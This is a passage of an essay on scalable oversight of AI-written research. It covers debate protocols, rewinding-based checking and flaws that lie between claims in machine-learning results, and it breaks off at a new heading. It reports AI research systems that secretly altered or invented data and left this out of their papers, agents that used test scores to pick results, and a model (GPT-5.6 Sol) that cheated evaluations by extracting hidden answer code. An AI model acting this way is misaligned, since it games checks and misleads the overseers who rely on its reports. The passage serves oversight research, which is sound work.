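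One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument is of this suspicious kind. That would probably work for RSA-2048. But in physics, the expert's suspicion may rest on an intuition they can't justify to the judge, such as a sense that one approach usually turns out messy and another clean.

The evidence for the problem is informal. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the flawed arguments. But mathematics provides some support, since experts there have believed incorrect proofs for years.

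### Making the author find the critic's mistake

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, reverses the burden. The critic no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities. The author of the argument, called the prover, then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The critic is called the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

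1. The prover answers the main question with yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

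In each round, a program compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by the new estimates for its subclaims. The prover scores points if the two differ in the direction it named and loses them if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new estimates. The points at stake grow each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early loses more when the prover exposes them than it gained before.

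Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and most likely picks a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to one percentage point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward and loses, whereas in ordinary debate the critic loses when nobody can locate the flaw.

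Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover can secure a certain minimum score against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of dividing the question. For any dishonest prover, some estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover can keep the prover's average score below this minimum, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Both guarantees concern the scores that the two sides receive in training, so they don't ensure that the judge can identify the right answer in each individual debate.

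A step is stable if small doubts about its subclaims add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, a step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. This definition is from the July 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version used a different one, which led to an error in the main theorem.

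If two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. Other conclusions require every subclaim to be true. If one of 200 subclaims is false and it could equally be any of them, each has only a 0.5% chance of being false, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 200. The weakest-link rule therefore produces the least stable kind of argument.

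When an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it. This is the safer mistake, but it could rule out a lot of good research. The estimator may also need too much computation. The proven limit on its computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. A trained model might need far less, but a vote among many studies, the paper's example of a stable argument, would take a lot of computation to handle in one step.

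These guarantees are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider how to build them into the training of language models the central empirical question. They suggest training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-trained estimator. They also leave open what to do about systematic errors in human judgment. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the last round rewards whichever side agrees with them.

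### Refusing arguments that depend on every detail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this protocol, an author divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. A critic may object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, and the author then loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there.

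In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. If most of them don't, at least a quarter of the papers the agent listed as supportive are not, so a critic who checks one listed paper at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the false claim. If the agent instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong one would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the critic can object instead of checking them all.

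If an argument has d levels and each has a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, the probability is at least 1 in 64, and 147 debates would expose the false conclusion at least 90% of the time. If each claim in that three-level argument had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 leaf claims.

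This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. The critic also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them.

Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best such a protocol can do. If a human verdict is the only way to learn whether a leaf claim is true, any method needs roughly ρᵈ verdicts. Under the weakest-link rule, ρ equals the number of subclaims per claim, so ρᵈ is the number of leaf claims in the tree. No arrangement of debates can then do much better than checking every leaf, unless the critic has another way to know where the flaw is.

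The calculation assumes that human verdicts are always correct. If judges instead wrongly reject 1% of sound claims, and one lost debate is enough to reject the result, a sound result survives 147 debates only 23% of the time. With three independent judges for each verdict, it survives about 96% of the time.

### Questioning an AI system that can't remember

Debate assumes that at least one of the two AI systems argues for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by using developers' control over the machine that runs an AI system. Developers can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, which the system answers with no memory of the first. This extends cross-examination of a saved copy, because the checker can repeat it as often as needed.

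The AI system first fixes its answers to all the questions that call for human judgment, along with a record of how the conclusion follows from them. The checker asks to see only a few entries. Before each request, it resets the system to its state just after it fixed its answers, so the system can't adapt one answer to fit another. The checker uses these entries to confirm that the conclusion follows from the recorded answers, then compares a random sample of the answers with real human verdicts.

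Sampling is enough only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change it. If more than 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to produce a false conclusion, ten random checks would find at least one of those errors more than 97% of the time. If one wrong answer in 200 could produce it, ten checks would find that answer only about 5% of the time, which is the same problem as with the spot checks at the start of this section.

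Guan and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier, which was given only six pixels of an image at a time, replaced the human judge. The conclusion to be checked was that most of these six-pixel samples pointed to a particular digit. The number of samples ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the checker needed only about 76 of the classifier's outputs each time to reduce the chance of accepting a false conclusion to less than one in a trillion.

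The test shows that checking can still take little work as the calculation grows, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues selected images where the vote was not close, and they point out that anyone could have estimated the majority from about as many random glimpses without an AI system's help. They have not yet tested the method on the kind of calculation it is meant for, in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

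Two of its conditions are hard to meet for AI agents that do research. First, someone has to write down in advance a fixed procedure for getting from the individual verdicts to the conclusion. Second, the system must have no memory outside the saved state. If an agent can leave notes in a file or send messages to another agent, it could find out what the checker has already asked, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

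### Whether research results meet these conditions

Some parts of a typical machine-learning result would hold even if a few measurements were wrong. Suppose the researchers tested method M and the baseline on 1,000 prompts each, and the grader marked 70 of M's answers and 180 of the baseline's as deceptive. At least 110 of the 2,000 marks would have to be wrong for the two rates to be equal. A grader that errs on 2% of answers makes about 40 mistakes, too few to close the gap. A reviewer could check a few hundred randomly chosen marks and get a good idea of whether the error rate is closer to 2% or to 5.5%.

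Other parts are not stable. Even if every mark is correct, the conclusion could be wrong if the test prompts were in the training data, the two models started from different versions, or M's model got more training. The claims that rule out these problems must all be true, and a majority of other evidence can't make up for one that is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems divide into those that need precision, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Software could verify the first kind completely, and debate could handle the second. This would work for much of the tree for method M, because a script can search all the training data for test prompts, while people sample the grader's marks. But it leaves out claims that require judgment and have no backup, such as the claim that the test prompts represent deception in general. Li and colleagues'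 social science example has a similar gap, because a good paper also has to meet unstated requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup results and then reporting the most surprising one.

Researchers can make a result more stable by repeating the test. If five teams test method M separately, all five report success, and the rule is to accept the majority's finding, three of the reports would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity of that step is then 5/3, compared with 5 if all five reports had to be right. Each team would need its own graders and test prompts, because a mistake in shared ones could affect all five reports.

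Short trees don't need any of this. The argument for method M is sensitive, but it has only five leaf claims, so reviewers can check them all. The problem arises when an argument is both long and sensitive, and nobody knows how many research results are like that.

Researchers could find out by surveying a few dozen published results that come with code. They would have people write a full claim tree for each result, then identify, at each level, which combinations of false subclaims would overturn the claim above. This would show how sensitive each step is to false subclaims and how many verdicts are needed to catch a false conclusion. Someone other than the tree's author should count the combinations, since an author could list the same evidence several times to make the argument look more stable than it is.

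A second test would measure how often flaws are impossible to locate. AI systems would write long arguments for conclusions that experiments had already confirmed or refuted. Critics with the same ability and computing budget, but no access to those experiments, would say whether they believed each conclusion and which step they considered weakest. If critics recognised most of the false conclusions and named the flawed steps, ordinary debate would be enough. If they recognised the false conclusions but blamed the wrong steps, obfuscated arguments would be a practical problem for research review. The sound arguments would show how often critics object to a correct step.

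## Do flaws in machine-learning research sit inside claims or between them?

The tree for method M is short enough for reviewers to check every step, but they could still easily accept a false conclusion because the example contains a flaw that none of the five file checks can reveal.

### The flaw in the example

Method M left the rate of deceptive answers at 20% of the test prompts but changed their style. The baseline model states plain falsehoods, while M's model gives evasive answers that are literally true but misleading. The grader catches 90% of deceptive answers in the baseline's style but only 35% of those in M's style, so the measured deception rate is 18% (0.90 × 20%) for the baseline and 7% (0.35 × 20%) for M's model.

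The grader's only mistakes are deceptive answers that it marks as honest. It makes this mistake on 2% of the baseline's answers, so it agrees with human labels on the other 98%, as the third leaf claim states. It would agree with people on only 87% of M's answers, but nobody labelled those. All five leaf claims are true, but M has no effect on deception.

This flaw lies between two claims. The claim about human labels covers only the baseline's answers, but the claim about 18% and 7% relies on the grader for both models. A reviewer who checks either claim against its own file is right to pass it.

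Defenders of stepwise checking can reasonably reply that if every leaf claim is true but the root claim is false, at least one inference step must be invalid, and the judge of that step can reject it. This check is also local: for method M, the judge sees five short sentences side by side and might notice that one of them mentions only the baseline.

Critics can answer that the judge must also know that the mismatch matters. The claim about human labels also leaves out the length of the answers, their topics and the date of the test, and a judge can't reject a result for every omission. Someone who has worked with automatic graders knows that their accuracy can depend on writing style and that training can change a model's style, but claim trees were supposed to make this kind of knowledge unnecessary.

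The wording could also hide the problem. If the claim said that the grader agrees with people on 98% of "a sample of answers", it would still be true, but only the person with the spreadsheet could see that every answer came from the baseline. A different person judges the inference step, without seeing the spreadsheet.

The critics are probably right that finding this flaw takes expertise, but a non-expert could confirm it. Once someone asks for human labels on M's answers, anyone can count how often they match the grader's. In a sample of 100, people would disagree with the grader about 13 times. If they disagreed only twice, the grader's mistakes could explain about two points of M's rate, and most of the 11-point gap would remain. An expert is needed mainly to decide which comparisons the tree must contain.

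### Leakage between training and test data

Several well-known flaws in machine-learning research lie between claims. One is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training. A search for test prompts in the training data finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. It also misses cases where developers use test scores to decide when to stop training. To expose these cases, someone has to compare where the training and test data came from, or compare the training decisions with when the developers ran the test.

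Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for leakage. They gave the systems an invented task in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that didn't use those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

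Luo and colleagues found no leakage of this kind, but found that the systems sometimes changed the data. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and three of those runs scored 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. Both of Agent Laboratory's papers on those runs and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers left this out.

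A paper may describe one dataset while its code loads another. A reviewer who compared the paper's score with the program's output could still find that they matched. The problem appears only when someone checks the paper's description of the dataset against the code.

### Unequal tuning of baselines

A method's score depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers usually try several values. If they try 30 combinations of settings for method M but use the defaults for the baseline, M may win because of the search. The claim that both models had the same starting point and the same compute can still be true, because it concerns only the two final runs. Someone has to count the combinations tried for each method, including abandoned ones, to expose the problem.

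In this case, another team using the same settings would get M's score again. But it is a mistake to credit M with the whole improvement, because the baseline might have improved as much with 30 attempts.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One agent studied how to control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After an AI reviewer rejected an early draft, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the main claim. The measurements behind that claim could all have been accurate and still not have supported it.

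The other agent designed a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agent compared its detector with an earlier one, D3M, but wrote its own version of D3M although the original code was public. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer of the paper, asked for a comparison between the two versions. If the agent's version was weaker than the original, the score reported for D3M would be correct for the code the agent ran but would still make the new detector look too good.

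### Selection after the fact

Training involves chance, so repeated runs of one method give different scores. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 5 runs is on average about 2.3 points above the mean, the best of 20 about 3.7, and the best of 100 about 5.0.

Suppose the researchers report the best of 20 runs for method M and a single run for an equally good baseline. M will appear 3.7 points better on average. The log of M's best run will match the score in the paper, so a reviewer can discover the problem only by comparing the number of runs for each method. If the researchers also reported the best of 20 baseline runs, the false advantage would disappear on average, although both scores would be too high.

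The same thing can happen when researchers choose between versions of a method. They normally choose using a validation set and save the test set for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems follow this practice. They took five versions from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would still have chosen the same versions.

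After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the lowest-ranked version in 49% of 200 trials, having never picked it before. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10% of trials, up from 1%. The programs that chose the best version had access to the test scores, and nothing prevented them from using the scores.

These two systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old. Kirgis and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the logs. Seven of the colleagues they surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to report results selectively, but the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative findings. The result is encouraging, but it comes from very few projects.

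### How much logs and code help

If a paper's statements are accurate and the flaw lies in how the work was done, a reviewer who reads only the paper should do badly at detecting it. Luo and colleagues tested this with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reviewer. For each of four flaws, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

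| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Misleading choice of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |

The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the papers, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its detection of leakage improved the most, and selection after the fact remained the hardest flaw to catch.

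The test was easier than a real review in two ways. The model's instructions described the flaw it should look for. Luo and colleagues also planted the leakage cases themselves, by changing the code and then altering the logs to match, and real leakage may leave less obvious traces.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where far fewer than half of projects may have a given flaw. If one in ten did, fewer than one in four of the model's warnings would be correct at these average rates. Someone would then have to decide which warnings to believe, and a non-expert might find that as hard as judging the inference step.

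### Two papers that the reviewers rejected

The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives a better idea of which flaws remain when an AI agent has plenty of time and money. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The published reviews are detailed enough to sort the objections by what a judge would have to look at.

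Most of the objections to single passages concern the writing. The reviewers complained about confusing notation, irrelevant engineering details and poorly reported results from AI graders. Neither reviewer identified a false number, and Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the paper he reviewed.

The more serious objections are mostly about how claims fit together:

- The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality. It then measured the trait by counting words from a list typical of that trait. The training could have raised this score by changing only the model's vocabulary.
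- The main results of the same paper covered five traits, and they did not hold when the agent extended the test to ten.
- The tabular agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this "a huge leap".
- The new detector beat two earlier ones on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper didn't compare it with the earlier detectors there.
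- The main text and an appendix of the tabular paper described the detector's alarm rule in two different ways.

A non-expert could have found some of these flaws. Ordinary logic is enough to see that a few failed attempts don't prove something impossible, and a careful reader could compare the results for five and ten traits. The word-count problem is harder to notice, and it closely resembles the grader problem in the example of method M.

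Other objections depended on knowledge from outside the paper. Nguyen recognised the new detector as either an existing method or part of one, which no comparison within the paper could have shown.

Helper agents also misreported results five times during the work, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error each time. So checks on single results apparently worked well in these projects, and most of the important flaws that remained lay between claims.

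Two papers are too few to estimate how common this is. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and they knew that AI agents had written the papers. Some of their objections were about how interesting the results were, not whether they were true. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, including the one about the failed signals, so finding these flaws doesn't always require a human expert. But those AI reviewers read whole papers rather than single steps, and Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have approved a good paper.

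### Errors in proofs and medical reasoning

In mathematics, the errors that survive step-by-step checking seem to lie more often inside the steps than between them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined 200 AI-written solutions in which experts had labelled every step. The experts had marked every step as correct in 42 of the solutions, but five of these turned out to be invalid. Four contained a false step that the experts had missed, and the fifth left out half of the proof.

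One of the false steps was the claim that when a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, every cut must run all the way across. A drawing with one wide rectangle above two narrow ones disproves this, because the cut between the lower two stops at the upper one. A reader needs only that claim and a pencil to find the mistake, yet an expert who checked the solution missed it. The omitted half of the fifth proof is a different problem, because a judge who looks at one step at a time has nothing to reject.

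Nie and colleagues also built a system in which a language model splits a solution into parts, looks for possible errors in each part, and then checks each suspected error separately. The model has access to the whole solution throughout, because earlier research had found that judging parts in isolation can produce false alarms. It looks for missing pieces of the argument only when it considers the solution as a whole.

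The system caught 58% of invalid solutions to research-level problems when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. The same model caught 36% when it voted repeatedly on whole solutions. This supports dividing the search for errors, but it doesn't support Ought's practice of hiding the rest of the argument from the judge.

The system also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. Under the weakest-link rule, a reviewer would have rejected all 11 papers over these local errors.

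Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, examine one reason step checks can miss the source of an error. A mistake may look plausible when it occurs and cause visible problems only later. For example, a doctor may settle too early on a diagnosis that fits the first symptoms, and every later step may follow from that diagnosis. Wang and colleagues therefore check both whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next. They prove that the first check alone can't always reveal where an argument starts to go wrong. The proof depends heavily on how they define the two checks, so their experiments are more informative.

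Four language models checked medical reasoning with planted errors. When they checked each step only against the earlier ones, they located the first error in 12% to 34% of flawed cases. With Wang and colleagues' method, they located it in 27% to 42%, but they also rejected sound reasoning more often.

The same experiments support critics less than they might expect, because reading the entire argument at once was not generally better than checking it step by step. Across four models and two kinds of problem, step-by-step checking located the first error more often in five of eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two.

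Which step came first often doesn't matter when deciding whether to accept a result, because one rejected step is enough to reject it. But claim trees discard some of the evidence that Wang and colleagues use. A judge of an inference step must pass a suspicious conclusion if it follows from the claims beneath it, even though the suspicion is a good reason to recheck those claims.

Machine-learning research probably has more flaws between claims than mathematics does. A step in a proof has to follow with certainty, so a gap in the reasoning usually makes some particular step wrong. A machine-learning result is often a comparison between two methods, which holds only if nothing else that matters differs between them, and no set of leaf claims can list every other difference that might matter.

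### Logs, comparison claims and reruns

A log of every run would make selection after the fact and unequal tuning much easier to find. A reviewer could count the runs and see, for example, whether M had 20 and the baseline only one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for papers by AI research systems.

The main weakness is that a system can leave runs out of a log it writes itself. An independent record of processor time would help. If a cloud provider charged for 100 hours and the runs in the log add up to 60, the researchers have to account for the other 40. A non-expert can do this calculation, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

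A second remedy is to write the comparisons down as claims of their own. Whenever a tree says that one method beats another, it would also have to state that:

- both methods had the same number of tuning attempts
- the researchers ran both the same number of times and chose the reported run by the same rule
- neither the training nor the choice of settings used the test data
- the grader agrees with people equally well on both methods' answers.

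With these additions, the flaw in method M becomes a false leaf claim that a non-expert can find with a spreadsheet of human labels. Of the possible improvements to claim trees, this one probably takes the least work, because experts can write the list once and use it for many results.

But the list won't cover every case. Five leaf claims form only 10 pairs, but the roughly 120 claims in a typical paper form 7,140, which is too many for reviewers to compare. An AI system trained against the list may also exploit whatever the list leaves out. Experts would have to keep adding to the list as they discover new flaws.

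Independent reruns work best against selection after the fact. If M is no better than the baseline, new runs won't reproduce the lead from a lucky best run. With a standard deviation of 2 points, five new runs of each method would usually distinguish a real lead of 3.7 points from no lead. These runs take little compute when training lasts half an hour, but a great deal for a large model.

But a hundred reruns of method M with the same grader would keep giving about 18% and 7%. To find leakage, unequal tuning or a biased grader, the second team would have to collect new test prompts, do its own tuning of the baseline and label answers from both models. This requires expertise and can take much of the effort of the original study.

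### A count of real flaws

These studies don't establish what share of flaws lies between claims. Luo and colleagues looked only for four kinds of flaw they had chosen in advance, and Shen and colleagues counted only mismatches between a report and its code.

A better count would start with about 200 machine-learning results that later work has overturned and whose flaws researchers now understand. People who don't know what went wrong would write a claim tree for each original result, since anyone who knew would naturally write a claim that exposes the flaw. Two experts would then independently assign each flaw to one of these groups:

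- A leaf claim is false.
- The leaf claims are true, and the text of an inference step is enough to show that it doesn't follow.
- The leaf claims are true, and the flaw appears only in a comparison with another claim or file.
- Nothing in the tree concerns the flaw.

Non-experts should also judge the relevant steps, since experts may overestimate how obvious a flaw is from the text.

The share of flaws that non-experts would catch depends heavily on where the flaws are. Suppose they catch 80% of false leaf claims and 20% of all other flaws. If one flaw in ten lies outside the leaf claims, they would catch 74% of flaws overall. If half do, they would catch 50%, and if four in five do, only 32%. A sample of 200 flaws would be enough to tell these cases apart, since it would give the share lying outside the leaf claims to within about seven percentage points.

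The sample contains only flaws that someone has found and explained, so it would need some correction. If false leaf claims are easier to find than flaws between claims, the count would make them look more common than they are. The organisers could reduce this bias by adding results that other teams have failed to reproduce and paying experts to find out why. They should also include recent papers by AI agents, because the agents may not make the same mistakes as people.

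## Framing choices and missing evidence

Checking every claim in the tree can miss flaws in what the researchers chose to ask, count or leave out, because the tree contains only what they asserted. Suppose they test method M only with prompts about facts, never about the model's own actions. The model could then lie about what it has done without affecting any number in the tree. Every leaf claim would still be true and no two claims would conflict, so a reviewer could find the problem only by thinking of a kind of prompt the researchers didn't use.

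In three cases from 2026, such choices could have led even a reviewer who confirmed the main figures to the wrong conclusion.

### How to count a run that cheated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task an AI agent can handle. It gives the agent tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day or more, then estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. This 50% time horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

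In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what happens to these runs:

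| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

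The root claim of a claim tree could be that Sol can do 11-hour tasks about half the time. A non-expert could open the run records, confirm which runs METR had marked as cheating, repeat the calculation and accept the claim. The same person could check a tree built on the third rule just as carefully and accept 270 hours instead. Neither tree would give them a reason to ask about the other rules.

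Each rule for scoring a cheating run has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

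METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but a reader with only a claim tree couldn't tell whether anyone had removed anything.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. To play them, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between moves.

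In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which created the games, reports one model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

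Both scores are reasonable measures. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two features it also uses in its products.

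OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the figure spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. A non-expert could have confirmed both scores and concluded that Astra was 92 points better, although the difference is 55 points when both models use the same harness.

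That mistake is a cross-claim flaw, and requiring a claim that both models used the same harness would expose it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness, which makes such a claim easy to check. But someone still has to decide which harness suits the conclusion. If the root claim is that Astra has almost mastered these games, only one harness's results support it, and nothing in either tree would show which harness to use.

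### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to solve it. The solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named *get_annotation*, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered requirements missing from the description, such as when a description asked for a single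 repair but the tests checked three.

OpenAI also found that every model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Faulty tests lower scores, and exposure to the answers raises them. A non-expert could correctly count the passes in the log behind the leading score of 80.9% and conclude that the model can solve about four in five such problems, when its real ability could be higher or lower.

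The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. Searching among failures is also a better way to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems were also broken. This time the faults included tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

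### Errors of interpretation

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe formally what a step checker can't see. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each of which lists what the solver has established so far. Every move to a new state needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem as its justification. AI judges should accept step i only if

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P).

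Here Δ is the set of changes between two states, and L is the set of changes that the justification eᵢ permits, given the previous state and the problem P. The justification has to permit every change. If a solver adds an assumption without saying so, it should show up as an unjustified change.

In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, a model that judged each proof step by step caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while the same model caught 20 when it judged whole proofs. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. A good format can therefore reveal some kinds of missing information.

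But Saldivar and Slivinski also note that if an error leaves every state unchanged and every step within its permission, a verifier that sees only the states and justifications cannot detect it. For example, if a solver reads "at most" as "at least" and writes this into the first state, every later step may still follow perfectly. The meaning of a word can also shift gradually over several steps without any single step looking wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski call these errors of interpretation, as opposed to errors of derivation.

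They divide the chance of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed).

If 30% of flaws are not exposed and judges miss 20% of the rest, 44% of all flaws get through. Perfect judges would reduce this only to 30%.

*Theoria* has a separate judge compare the first state with the problem text to catch some misreadings. The judge can do this because someone other than the solver wrote the problem. In research, the system that does the work may also formulate the question, and then a judge has no text to check against unless someone wrote the question down earlier. Even a written question may not be specific enough. For example, "How long a task can Sol complete?" doesn't specify how to treat a run in which Sol cheated.

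### Whether a check addresses the claim

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) finds the same problem in the checking itself. It distinguishes the author's claim, the artefact someone runs to check it, such as a script, and the resulting verdict. Reliable software makes the verdict on the artefact trustworthy, but it can't guarantee that the artefact matches the claim. For method M, the claim is about deception, but the script only counts a grader's marks.

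Eigner and colleagues count an artefact as matching a claim only if it establishes the claim with the same objects, conditions and conclusion, including every quantitative detail. In statistics, this requirement covers the population, the choice of test and any correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

They tried part of their procedure on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings, refuting the first and proving the second. Only the claim's author can say which one they meant.

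Automation can't always remove this need for a decision. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. The paper also shows that a Lean proof can establish a weaker statement than the written proof it is supposed to verify. The first result concerns the hardest cases, and many claims in a machine-learning paper are much easier to interpret.

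Eigner and colleagues conclude that agreement between checkers is never evidence that they checked the right claim, because they may all have misread it in the same way. This conclusion seems too strong when the checkers are people who read the claim independently, since they would probably disagree more often about an ambiguous claim than a clear one. It is more convincing when the checkers are copies of one AI system.

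### True evidence that steers a judge

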